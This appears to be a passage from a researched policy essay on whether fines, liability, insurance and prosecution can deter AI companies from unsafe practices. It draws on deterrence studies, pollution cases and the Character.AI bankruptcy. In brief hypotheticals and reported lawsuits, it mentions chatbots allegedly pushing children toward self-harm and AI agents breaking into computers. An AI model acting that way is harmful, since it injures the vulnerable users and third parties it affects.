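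The closest evidence to a direct comparison for companies comes from Australian nursing homes. John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai's *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), one of the studies in the 2014 review, asked managers of about 400 homes how likely the authorities were to detect a breach, how likely punishment was after detection, and how severe it would be. It then compared their answers with how well each home complied with standards of care. Homes complied somewhat better when their managers thought detection was likely, but this link was weak and did not always hold. Compliance did not vary with how likely or how severe managers thought punishment would be.

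Much of the harm in nursing homes comes from neglect, such as not turning a resident in bed, so it resembles unintended harm from AI more than burglary does. But a survey taken at one time may understate the deterrent effect, because a manager whose home has just failed an inspection may therefore rate the chance of detection as high.

### How far AI companies resemble paper mills

AI developers and deployers, like paper mills, repeatedly make similar decisions. A developer has lawyers to track fines in its industry, so if a competitor is fined for skipping a test, the developer can run that test before its own next release. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a single fine could influence all of them. But a regulator with so few companies to watch might also go years without fining anyone, and Shimshack and Ward measured the effect of a fine only over the following year.

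Publicity from regulators may work well on developers, since they compete for scarce engineers who can easily leave. It would probably add most in cases that outsiders wouldn't otherwise hear about, such as a missing incident report. It would probably add less in cases like the police handcuffing of Taki Allen, which CNN covered without any regulator's press release.

The pollution results are harder to apply where the rules are vague. A mill can measure its discharge against a numerical limit, so it knows when it is in breach and can see why another mill was fined. California's 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is similarly clear. But a duty to take reasonable care is vaguer, and a developer that reads about a negligence verdict against a competitor may not know whether its own safeguards would have satisfied the jury.

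The evidence against harsher penalties also counts less against larger AI fines than it first appears to. It comes mostly from people who chose to commit crimes, many of them young, and it concerns sentences that were already long. California's $1 million maximum fine is only 0.005 percent of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Even if penalties have diminishing returns as they get larger, raising a fine this small could make a real difference. A company is also likely to give future penalties more weight than a thief would. If it discounts the future at 8 percent a year, it would treat a fine due in three years as if it were 79 percent of that fine today.

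These considerations apply to calculated shortcuts. Inspections can help with lapses in a way that larger fines can't, because an inspector can tell a company about a problem it doesn't know it has. If someone had asked Baltimore County's schools for their training logs in September 2025, the district might have trained the principal properly before the alert in October.

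## Do the people who could be penalised know what the penalties are?

In Becker's and Shavell's formulas, whoever decides how careful to be knows the size of the penalty and the chance of having to pay it. In practice, people act on what they believe these to be. In the earlier example, raising the penalty from $5 million to $50 million made it cheaper for a company to run a safety test than to skip it. But if the manager in charge thinks the penalty is still $5 million, he will still skip the test.

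The law professor Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley argue in *Does Criminal Law Deter?* (2004) that changes to criminal rules rarely affect behaviour. To be deterred, a would-be offender has to know the rule, have it in mind when he acts, and conclude that he would lose more than he would gain by breaking it. Robinson and Darley think these conditions hold only in unusual situations, and that the deterrent effect is minor even then.

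### What people believe about criminal punishment

Some American states have criminal laws that most others lack. In Wisconsin, a passer-by has to help a crime victim if he can do so safely, and in South Dakota, people have to report a felon they know about. For *The Ex Ante Function of the Criminal Law* (2001), Darley, Robinson and Carlsmith asked 203 university employees in four such states whether characters in short stories had committed a crime. People who lived under an unusual law described it no differently from people who didn't, although almost half of the sample had a postgraduate degree. Participants seemed to guess the law from their own sense of right and wrong.

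People could guess some AI rules correctly. An engineer who has never read a statute can suspect that ignoring a tester's warning will get the company into trouble. But he can't tell from his conscience alone how soon a frontier developer has to report a safety incident, or that the deadline is shorter in New York than in California.

People also know little about how harshly their local courts punish. Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005), in *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, telephoned 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties and asked how certain, severe and swift punishment was there for homicide, robbery, aggravated assault and burglary. They compared the answers with actual punishment levels. Of 20 estimates of the link between perceived and actual punishment, two were positive and statistically significant, one was negative and significant, and 17 could not be distinguished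 from zero. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20.

Most of these residents had no plans to rob anyone, so they had little reason to find out the penalties. But according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, criminals' perceptions of punishment did not differ significantly from other people's. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* (2022) also found that perceptions did not match actual punishment.

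Kleck's finding creates a problem for much of the research on deterrence. He notes in *Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks* that more than 80 percent of deterrence studies in economics journals compare whole areas. If the residents of a county don't know that it punishes crime harshly, its low crime rate must have some other cause, such as more criminals being locked up.

In *Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System*, Lochner (2003) studied how such beliefs form, using two surveys that followed young Americans for several years. One asked teenage boys how likely the police would be to arrest them if they stole a car. White boys put the chance at 64 percent on average, Hispanic boys at 54 and black boys at 52, while the real figure for car thefts was about 10 percent. Even boys who had recently stolen a car said 40 to 50 percent, though some may have meant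 the chance of getting caught eventually, after many thefts.

These estimates barely varied with the local arrest rate. Where the county's rate was 10 percentage points higher, boys put their own chance of arrest only 1.3 points higher, and the link disappeared once Lochner took account of age, race and whether they lived in a metropolitan area. Together, all the factors he measured, including family background and test scores, explained no more than 3 percent of the variation in the estimates.

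Experience had more effect. Young men who committed crimes and got away with it lowered their estimates of the risk. Those who were arrested tended to raise theirs, though this result was often too imprecise to be sure of. A brother's crimes and arrests also seemed to affect their estimates, but being the victim of a crime did not, even though such crimes usually go unpunished. The changes wore off quickly. *Recency and decay effects in sanction risk updating* (2026) found the same pattern in two other surveys, where a recent arrest raised people's sense of risk but an older one had little effect.

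This is discouraging for general deterrence, which relies on people learning from the punishment of strangers. Correcting false beliefs could also weaken deterrence, because the boys overestimated their risk of arrest. Lochner calculated that a boy who thought his chance of arrest was 10 percentage points higher was almost 5 percent less likely to steal a car, so publishing the true arrest rate might have led to more thefts.

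Police patrols reduce crime even though people know little about punishment. A burglar can see a patrol car without knowing the county's arrest rate. The criminologist Robert Apel reviewed the research in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime* (2013) and again in a later article with the same main title. He concludes that people have a general but imperfect idea of the punishments the law allows, and that they react to changes in enforcement, especially for offences they might commit themselves. Californians with two strikes had already been through the courts twice, so they had good reason to know what a third conviction would mean.

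### What managers remember about other companies' fines

In 1995 a chemical plant in Kentucky stored fuming sulphuric acid in a tank with iron pipes instead of steel ones, and did not inspect the pipes. They corroded, about 24,000 gallons of acid solution escaped into the air, and 1,000 people had to leave their homes. The company paid an $850,000 penalty and spent $650,000 on an emergency warning system.

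For *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005), Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan chose this case and seven others that the US Environmental Protection Agency had publicised in 2000. They telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 facilities in the same industries and areas. Only 42 percent recognised the case from their own industry when an interviewer described it, but 89 percent could remember at least one fine on another company in the past year or two.

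The managers were bad at estimating fines. Of those who guessed the fine in their industry's case, 68 percent were too low by roughly a factor of ten, and only 4 percent were too high by that much. Even among managers who had heard of the case, 59 percent guessed far too low. In the skipped-test example, an underestimate this large would cancel the whole increase from $5 million to $50 million.

They rated the chance of detection much higher, with a median of 70 percent for a serious violation. This could make up for underestimating the fine. If the manager in the example believed that 70 percent of harms led to a penalty, when the true figure was 20 percent, he would expect skipping the test to cost $350,000 even at the old penalty. That is more than the $300,000 it would save, so he would run the test.

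About 63 percent of the facilities said that news of a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to act. Most had reviewed their existing programmes, and about a third had installed new equipment. Larger facilities were more likely to have acted, as were those whose managers could describe particular cases. But managers who expected a larger fine, or a higher chance of being caught and fined, were no more likely to have acted. This is weaker evidence against deterrence than it looks, because the survey compared managers' beliefs at the time of the interview with anything their facilities had ever done. A manager might have acted out of fear years earlier and become less worried since.

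Thornton and colleagues think most of these companies already meant to comply. In their view, news of a penalty reminded the companies to check whether they were complying and reassured them that competitors who cut corners get caught. If they are right, penalties can reduce lapses without frightening anyone. A developer that reads about a competitor's missed incident report might check whether its own alerts reach the right person. For that, it needs to know what the competitor did wrong, but hardly needs to know the size of the fine. Of the managers who could describe a case, 97 percent remembered the violation and 83 percent remembered the penalty.

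A large fine may still spread the reminder to more people. Thornton and colleagues searched for news coverage of 40 of the agency's press releases and found that only ten had received wide attention. The threshold seemed to be a fine above $4 million or a prison sentence of more than 41 months. The cases that managers remembered also tended to involve unusually large fines or prison.

Managers seem to care about the size of a fine when they are told it. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* gave environmental managers hypothetical choices that stated the size and likelihood of a fine, and the managers responded equally to both. Søren Winter and Peter May's study of Danish farmers, *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (2001), found that awareness of the rules themselves played a critical part in whether farmers followed them, and that a sense of duty and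 social pressure mattered as much as calculation.

### What businesses know about AI law

Surveys on AI law have mostly asked whether businesses know the rules, which is easier than knowing the penalties. In June 2025 the Dutch chamber of commerce, KVK, surveyed 651 entrepreneurs, from the self-employed to owners of medium-sized firms. According to KVK's *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act*, half did not know the AI Act, 7 percent were well informed about it and 2 to 3 percent were preparing for it. Yet three in ten already used tools such as ChatGPT.

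Surveys of larger or more specialised groups also found gaps in knowledge. Soon after the Act came into force in 2024, 24 percent of 602 German companies surveyed had not heard of it and 3 percent had studied it in depth, according to Silicon.eu's *Only One in Four Companies Engaged with the AI Act*. The Law Society of Ireland's *Many firms ‘unclear on AI obligations’* (2025) reports a survey by the law firm Arthur Cox of executives, lawyers and technical staff in Ireland who make decisions about AI. It found that a quarter of companies were unclear about their obligations. Awareness has probably grown since, because more of the Act now applies. But *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed 15 people, and about a third still rated their knowledge of the Act as low and another third as basic.

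Another way to gauge developers' awareness is to look at what they publish. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched more than four million descriptions of models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face about a month after the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Only 1,394 of them, or 0.033 percent, mentioned the Act. This is weak evidence of ignorance, because many of these projects probably have no duties under the Act and a developer can know the law without writing about it. But some developers who mentioned the Act misread it. One claimed an exemption because training its model had taken too little computing power, but the threshold it cited comes from non-binding guidance, not the Act. The owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, retired them partly to get ahead of the Act's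 requirements.

### Who knows the law and who makes the mistake

In a large company, the people who know the law and the people who build the product often work in different departments. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) asked 78 employees of a company with over 100,000 staff to classify their own AI projects by the AI Act's risk categories, using an online tool. Many struggled to understand terms such as "safety component", or to tell whether any of 20 other EU laws required an outside body to assess their product. The tool offered an expert's contact details, but only 9 percent of the 67 employees who used it unobserved looked them up. An employee who puts a project in the wrong category may never learn which duties apply to it or what the fine is for breaching them.

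To calculate an expected penalty, a company needs to know both the fine and how likely a harm is. Its lawyers are more likely to know the fine, and its engineers are more likely to know the risk of harm. An engineer who has seen an AI agent misbehave may not realise that the law requires a report, and the lawyer who knows the reporting deadline may never hear about the incident.

But the engineer doesn't always need to know the penalty. If a lawyer warns an executive that a late report could cost $1 million, the executive can pay for software that alerts the legal team whenever someone logs an incident. The engineer then only has to log incidents. However, an engineer who is tempted to deliberately skip a test has to expect some consequence for himself to be deterred. Interviews by Thornton and colleagues suggest that at least some environmental managers worried more about losing their jobs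 than about legal penalties, so a company may be able to pass on the threat of a fine by making safety part of how it judges its staff.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. Awareness of responsible AI had grown, but people often lacked the training and company support to act on it. People who use AI at work can also lack support. *Towards Human-Centered RegTech* (2025) interviewed 24 professionals who used language models in their jobs. They saw risks such as leaking confidential data, but their responsibilities were unclear and they had little support, so they improvised, for example by distorting what they typed in.

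### Frontier developers and small deployers

Ignorance of the law is probably a much smaller problem at frontier developers, which can afford specialist lawyers and in some cases have heard directly from the Commission. They also react to rules before anyone fines them. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) notes that Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. Such a company's lawyers would quickly notice a higher maximum fine, but they would find it harder to estimate the chance of paying it, because there are few past cases.

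Small deployers are more likely to be unaware of a penalty. In the Dutch survey, 22 percent of the smaller businesses expected the AI Act to affect them, compared with 44 percent of those with ten or more employees. Yet small firms may respond more strongly once they know. Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004), in *Motivating Management*, interviewed managers at chemical and electroplating plants and found that small and medium-sized firms worried far more about penalties than large ones did. For a school or a small clinic that uses AI, a letter explaining its duties and the existing fine might therefore be a stronger deterrent than a higher maximum fine.

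### A survey that would measure the threat

Nobody seems to have published a survey of how likely AI developers think a penalty is and how large they expect it to be. Researchers would have to question engineers, product managers, lawyers and executives separately, at developers and deployers of different sizes. They could describe a breach, such as reporting a safety incident to California two weeks late, and ask how likely the state would be to find out, how likely a penalty would then be, how much the company would pay and what would happen to the person responsible.

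The interviewers could then tell a randomly chosen half of the respondents the legal maximum and ask everyone how they would divide a fixed budget between safety and other work. If the two halves gave similar answers, telling people about the maximum would probably make little difference.

The questions should be about the respondent's own company. Thornton and colleagues asked about a hypothetical violator, so managers who considered themselves law-abiding may have been estimating somebody else's risk. People may also be reluctant to admit that they don't know the rules. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), an interview study on data quality and regulation, dealt with this by promising anonymity, using neutral language and asking how teams would realistically respond, including what they couldn't do. Repeating the survey after the first large fine on an AI developer, and again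 a year later, would show how many people in the industry had heard about it and how soon they stopped worrying.

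## What if the harm is larger than the company can pay?

Once a penalty exceeds a company's assets, raising it further gives the company no extra reason to be careful. A company with €50 million in assets would lose everything whether the penalty was €50 million or €500 million. Lawyers call a person or company that can't pay the full sum judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) added this limit to the economic model of care.

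In the earlier example, €1 million a year of testing cut the chance of a €100 million harm from 5 percent to 2 percent. When only one harm in five led to a payment, a payment of €500 million gave the company the right incentive. That doesn't work if the company has only €50 million. Testing then saves it at most €0.3 million a year (3 percent × one fifth × €50 million), however high the statutory maximum is, so the company won't spend €1 million on it. If every harm led to a payment, testing would save the company €1.5 million a year, which is more than it costs. Becker's formula treats the certainty and severity of a penalty as interchangeable, but only greater certainty would give this company a reason to test.

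Strict liability also works less well when a company can't pay for all the harm it causes. With ample assets, our company would withdraw the product that earns €1.5 million a year but does €2 million of harm. With only €50 million in assets, it expects to pay just €1 million a year for that harm, so it keeps selling the product. Shavell found that limited assets weaken the incentive to take care less under negligence, because a company that takes enough care owes nothing. If liability were certain, the test would be worthwhile for a company with more than €20 million in assets under negligence, but under strict liability the company would need more than about €33 million.

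Managers may fear bankruptcy more than these sums imply, since they could lose their jobs and reputations. But that fear doesn't grow much when a legislature raises a penalty the company already couldn't pay.

A small deployer could be unable to pay the damages for one serious injury, while a frontier developer could pay for most harms short of a catastrophe. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" liability unfair. A developer might therefore not have to pay for a catastrophe even if it could afford to.

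### Pesticides, parent companies and oil wells

In 1973 Allied Chemical handed over production of the pesticide Kepone to a small firm run by two of its former employees. The firm illegally discharged Kepone into the James River in Virginia, and Kepone dust covered the floor of its plant. The Environmental Protection Agency fined the firm $3.8 million, but by then it was worth $32, and it never paid.

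Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, tell this story and ask how common such arrangements are. They studied chemical spills across the United States from 1987 to 1995, when the number of states with strict liability for cleaning up contaminated sites rose from 27 to 40. In the other states, the government had to prove negligence. States with a history of serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. After accounting for this, they found that strict liability was associated with about half as many injuries from spills. Without that adjustment, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as comparable states. Because the result reverses with the statistical method, it isn't very secure, though injuries also declined slowly in the years after a state adopted strict liability.

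In strict-liability states, injuries rose with the number of plants that had fewer than 20 employees, but not with the number of larger plants. In negligence states, they rose with the number of larger plants instead. One would expect this pattern if large companies had passed their most dangerous work to small ones that couldn't pay for an accident. In the published version of the study, Alberini and Austin (2002) add that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown, so small firms may have specialised in riskier work without large companies splitting up to avoid liability.

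The evidence is stronger for parent companies. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company liable for the cost of cleaning up after an insolvent subsidiary. Some regional courts had held parents liable if they were able to control the subsidiary, while others already used a narrower test. The ruling therefore changed the law in only part of the country. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups of regions, allowing for differences between parent companies and between chemicals.

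In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parent companies had gained protection released 5 to 9 percent more toxic pollution into the ground than other plants. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, such as modifying equipment. Output and employment did not change measurably, so higher production doesn't explain the extra pollution. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, as Shavell's theory predicts. Much of this pollution was routine disposal, so the study is better evidence about calculated shortcuts than about lapses.

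Large companies can also avoid paying in full. Akey and Appel note that the EPA made clean-up claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of each claim.

One remedy is to make companies arrange the money in advance. A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas drillers to buy private cover for environmental damage that they couldn't pay for themselves. Insurers charged more to drillers with weak finances or poor safety records. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compared small drillers, which could previously have avoided such costs through bankruptcy, with large ones. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably after the law took effect, while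 large drillers' barely changed. A general change in drilling or inspections would probably have affected both groups.

The improvement came from changes in who was drilling as well as from greater care. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market. Boomhower found that most of the production moved to larger firms with better records. The public may benefit just as much when a careless driller leaves the market as when it becomes more careful.

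The Texas requirement did not solve the problem of abandoned wells. Mother Jones (2025) reports that regulators count more than 10,000 wells in the state with no known owner who could be made to clean them up. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue American wells are especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms, and that wells that change hands are less likely to be sealed at the end of their lives. Sealing a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. A company can avoid this cost by selling the well to a buyer who can't pay it.

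### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. Since then, American states and foreign regulators have investigated the company, and lawsuits have alleged that its chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

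The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says it wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows. Such a sale would let a buyer take over the platform without taking on the old company's debts. People with claims against the company would have to collect from whatever it has left, including the sale proceeds and any insurance. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are normally paid first.

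On December 2 Character.AI named the winning bidders in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The firm Smirks and Pangs bid just over $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for certain of the company's legal claims and a licence to some of its technology. Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that a Delaware court will consider the sales on December 7 and 8. State regulators are objecting.

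The bids total about $52 million. If a jury awarded a family about $243 million, the amount the Florida jury awarded against Tesla, the proceeds would cover roughly a fifth of it, even if nobody else had a claim. A company can thus become judgment-proof between the harm and the verdict. The threat of a $200 million verdict might have seemed real when investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion. By late 2026, raising such a verdict to $400 million would not have changed what the company could pay.

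The case doesn't show that the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy, that Character.AI took fewer precautions because it expected to escape paying, or that the families will get nothing. In 2024, a mother whose son had killed himself sued both Character.AI and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. Google can pay far more than Character.AI, but a court would have to find it responsible too.

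If the sale goes through, the platform will continue under a new owner, a company formed in November 2026 that belongs to an investment fund. Someone harmed by the platform after the sale could normally claim only against the new owner, not the fund. Unless the new owner has more money or insurance than the old company, the threat of a lawsuit could be just as limited.

### Charging for near misses

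Weil proposes punitive damages to address the risk of disasters that would bankrupt any developer or leave nobody to sue. He wants courts to charge developers for part of that risk in advance, when their systems cause a smaller harm that reveals the same danger.

Imagine that a flaw in a developer's safeguards creates a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion. On average, this risk costs society $100 million a year. A developer with $10 billion in assets can't pay more than that, so its expected liability for the disaster is only $1 million a year. Suppose the same flaw also creates a one-in-ten chance each year of a near miss that does $10 million of damage. If courts added $990 million in punitive damages for each near miss, the developer's expected liability would rise by $99 million a year, making up the difference.

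Such an award would be very hard to win under current American law. The punitive damages in the example are 99 times the victim's loss, far above the ratio the Supreme Court usually allows. Plaintiffs generally have to prove at least recklessness to get punitive damages, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on a harm that hasn't happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change.

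The award would also be hard to calculate. Nobody knows whether the chance of a particular disaster is one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, and using the second figure would make the award about a tenth as large. The proposal also relies on near misses happening first. If the disaster came without warning, there would be no earlier case in which a court could make the company pay for the risk, and Weil accepts that the threat might then be too weak.

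A developer might also prevent the near misses without making a disaster much less likely. For example, it could block the kind of break-in that led to a lawsuit but leave the agent just as likely to break in by other means. Weil would therefore base the damages on how closely the two risks are connected, and set them highest where the best precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of the larger one. This gives developers a better incentive, but it also makes the damages harder to calculate.

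### When insurers make companies safer

Weil would also require developers of dangerous systems to carry liability insurance. Companies that would probably be unable to pay damages in full have little reason to buy it voluntarily. In Shavell's example, if someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium goes toward losses he would never have had to pay.

Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for those losses through its premiums. Whether it also makes the company more careful depends on what the insurer can see. If our company has to insure against the whole €100 million harm, and the insurer charges only for expected claims, testing saves the company these sums each year:

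| Insurance | If every harm leads to a payment | If one in five does |
|---|---|---|
| None, with €50 million in assets | €1.5 million | €0.3 million |
| Full cover, premium depends on testing | €3 million | €0.6 million |
| Full cover, same premium either way | Nothing | Nothing |

If the insurer can check whether the company tests, insurance doubles the saving from testing. If it can't, the company has no financial reason to test, and insurance makes things worse. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer can reduce it by making the company pay the first part of any loss. Even when the insurer checks, the €1 million test isn't worthwhile if only one harm in five leads to a payment, because insurance can make up for the company's lack of money but not for harms that nobody traces to it.

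Shavell expected insurers to be better at checking equipment than behaviour. An AI insurer could confirm that a developer's software blocks releases that fail a test, or that an agent lacks permission to send emails. It would have more trouble telling whether human reviewers were paying attention. Insurance is therefore likely to encourage precautions that a company can buy once.

According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), insurance works as regulation when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. Insurers can inspect a company, fund safety research or refuse coverage. But critics have documented insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information. Trout argues that insurance helps most with rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, which companies are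 likely to underestimate and unable to pay for. It adds less for small risks and for harms to a company's own customers, because the company already has other reasons to avoid those.

Trout thinks frontier AI fits this description, but he thinks a broad requirement to buy insurance would do little good. He recommends a narrow requirement for catastrophic risks, with a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers. Such an insurer wouldn't have to undercut competitors, and each developer would have a stake in the others' safety. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it wholly owns, since it would then be insuring itself.

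One objection is that no insurer has the data to price an AI catastrophe. A single insurer could also misjudge the risk for the whole industry, with no competitor to expose the mistake. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that could benefit from more demand for insurance, although the company did not fund the research.

In 2026 the insurance market is still far from what Trout proposes. Specialist firms sell cover for AI failures, but since January many American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. Trout doesn't expect adequate cover for catastrophes to appear unless governments require it.

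### The nuclear precedent

An industry can share the cost of a very large accident, as American nuclear power does. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as since amended, the operator of a large reactor site must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $160 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants.

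The same arrangement would raise much less money from AI developers, because the United States has more than 90 reactors but only a few frontier developers. Five developers contributing $160 million each would raise $800 million. They could contribute more, but a flaw common to several of their systems might expose them to claims at the same time.

The Act also limits the industry's liability to the money in the scheme, and leaves Congress to decide how to pay for anything beyond it. Operators would pay nothing extra for a harm above that limit, so the judgment-proof problem returns for the largest accidents. Federal inspectors also supervise the plants, which makes it hard to tell how much of the industry's safety record is due to insurance.

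### Bonds, parent companies and earlier fines

A bond is money that a company sets aside, or pays someone else to guarantee, in case it fails to meet an obligation. Bonds work reasonably well for oil drilling because regulators know roughly what it costs to seal a well. They have no comparable figure for the damage an AI agent might do by breaking into a hospital's computers, so they could set the bond too low to make much difference, or so high that only the richest companies can operate.

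Requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets has a similar drawback. In Shavell's example, a chemical plant could do several million dollars of damage, but the expected harm is only about $100,000 because an accident is unlikely. A firm willing to pay that $100,000 should be allowed to run the plant, but a rule requiring $2 million in assets might exclude it. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) nevertheless found that such a rule can be better than compulsory insurance when insurers can't observe how careful a company is, because the companies that qualify still have their own money at stake.

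Courts or legislatures could also make parent companies pay for their subsidiaries' harms. The pollution that followed *Bestfoods* suggests this would make some subsidiaries more careful. But a parent could respond as Allied Chemical did, by giving the risky work to a separate company. Making every customer and investor liable would reach that company's backers, but also people who have no control over how it operates. Shavell thinks making others liable reduces risk only to the extent that they have assets to lose and can influence what the company does.

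A fine for skipping a precaution avoids much of the problem, because it doesn't have to be as large as the harm. If inspectors found half of all skipped tests, a fine of just over €2 million would be enough to make our company run its €1 million test. The company has €50 million in assets, so it could pay the fine. But the regulator has to know which tests to require, and a company that runs them all doesn't pay for any harm that still occurs.

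The last remedy Shavell considers is criminal punishment. A manager whose company has no assets left to lose may still fear prison.

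## Does the threat of prosecution make people more careful or more secretive?

An insurer can pay a company's damages, and companies often reimburse their managers' fines and legal costs, but a manager sentenced to prison has to serve the sentence personally.

In the earlier example, a company with €50 million in assets wouldn't spend €1 million a year on testing, because testing saved it at most €0.3 million, however high the penalty. Suppose its manager could go to prison for a harm he carelessly allowed, and would mind prison as much as losing €5 million. If one harm in five led to his conviction, testing would cut his yearly chance of prison by 0.6 percentage points, which is worth €30,000 to him. The company would pay the €1 million, so he would order the testing unless it cost him more than €30,000, perhaps through a smaller bonus. Because the company pays, he might also order precautions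 that cost far more than the harm they prevent.

Personal penalties can also help when the company is rich. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, imagine a worker who can cut the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4 percent to 1 percent by taking care, which costs him $2,000 in effort. After an accident, his employer can at most withhold his wages of about $32,000. Taking care saves him only about $970 in expected wages, so he doesn't do it. If the state can also fine him $100,000, taking care saves him about $4,000 in expected losses, so he does it. His employer has to pay him more to accept the risk of a fine, but its total cost per worker still falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because it pays for fewer accidents.

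A fine can't take more than the worker has. Polinsky and Shavell therefore consider prison worthwhile if it doesn't cost society too much, and Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) say it may be a second-best option when a person's assets or the legal maximum keeps fines too low.

The law students in Cardi, Penfield and Yoon's experiment responded to the threat of criminal punishment but not to the threat of damages. However, a manager may not know that the risk exists.

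### Crimes of carelessness

Some American offences don't require the defendant to have known that anything was wrong. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, about insanitary conditions in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. The next year, inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates", and that when a letter about Baltimore arrived he had checked that a vice-president was dealing with it. A jury convicted him anyway, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

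In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a food chain, for unsanitary conditions in a Baltimore warehouse. Under the responsible-corporate-officer doctrine, the government has to show that an executive had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so. The executive can answer that he was "powerless" to prevent it, since the law doesn't demand the impossible. Park had reason to doubt that his sanitation system worked, because the FDA had already warned him about similar conditions in Philadelphia, and largely the same people ran sanitation in both cities.

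The doctrine partly avoids Hall's objection that a threat can't deter someone who hasn't noticed the risk. Park had to set up an organisation that would detect mice in Baltimore, rather than detect them himself, and he had time to think about how to do it.

Judges can impose more than a token fine. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld three-month prison sentences for Jack and Peter DeCoster, two executives whose company had sold eggs contaminated with salmonella. They had pleaded guilty as responsible officers, and the court held that they didn't need to have known about the violation.

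The Clean Water Act punishes negligence. Edward Hanousek was in charge of a quarrying project beside an Alaskan railway and an oil pipeline. Workers had covered the pipeline near the site with a protective layer of sand and gravel, but they protected no more of it after he took over. In 1994 a digger operator broke the pipeline while Hanousek was at home, and thousands of gallons of oil may have reached the Skagway River. Hanousek got six months in prison. The appeals court held in 1999 that ordinary negligence was enough for a conviction, a lower standard than the "gross deviation" in the *Model Penal Code*.

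No comparable federal offence covers AI developers. Roll Call reported that Ohm told senators hacking laws could be of limited use because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. Hawley said his bill with Murphy would make AI companies liable for reckless design, which would partly close that gap. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* goes further, proposing strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks.

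### Corporate manslaughter in Britain and Australia

The United Kingdom's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, in force since April 2008, lets a court convict an organisation of causing a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, if the way senior managers ran its activities was a substantial part of the breach. The organisation faces an unlimited fine, but the Act doesn't make individuals liable.

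Campaigners had projected about 45 cases a year. According to the British workplace safety magazine Hazards, prosecutors listed 43 concluded cases between 2011 and June 2024, or about three a year. In research cited by the safety charity RoSPA, Scottish trade unions found no recorded prosecutions in Scotland.

Phelps, Jansz and colleagues (2025), in *Corporate Manslaughter in the UK*, call British prosecutions for serious safety offences "mostly underwhelming". Roper (2022), in *The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, thinks it unfair to call the Act a failure. Roper says the gap between expected and actual cases is smaller than people thought, and attributes most of it to the complex enforcement environment rather than the difficulty of proving that senior managers were involved.

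A few convictions could still frighten many companies. *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026), an article by the London law firm Kingsley Napley, credits the Act with a "transformative effect" on how businesses operate. Accidents killed more than 200 workers a year in Great Britain just before the Act and 138 in the year to March 2024, but deaths had already been falling for decades. Nobody seems to have published a causal study of the Act's effect.

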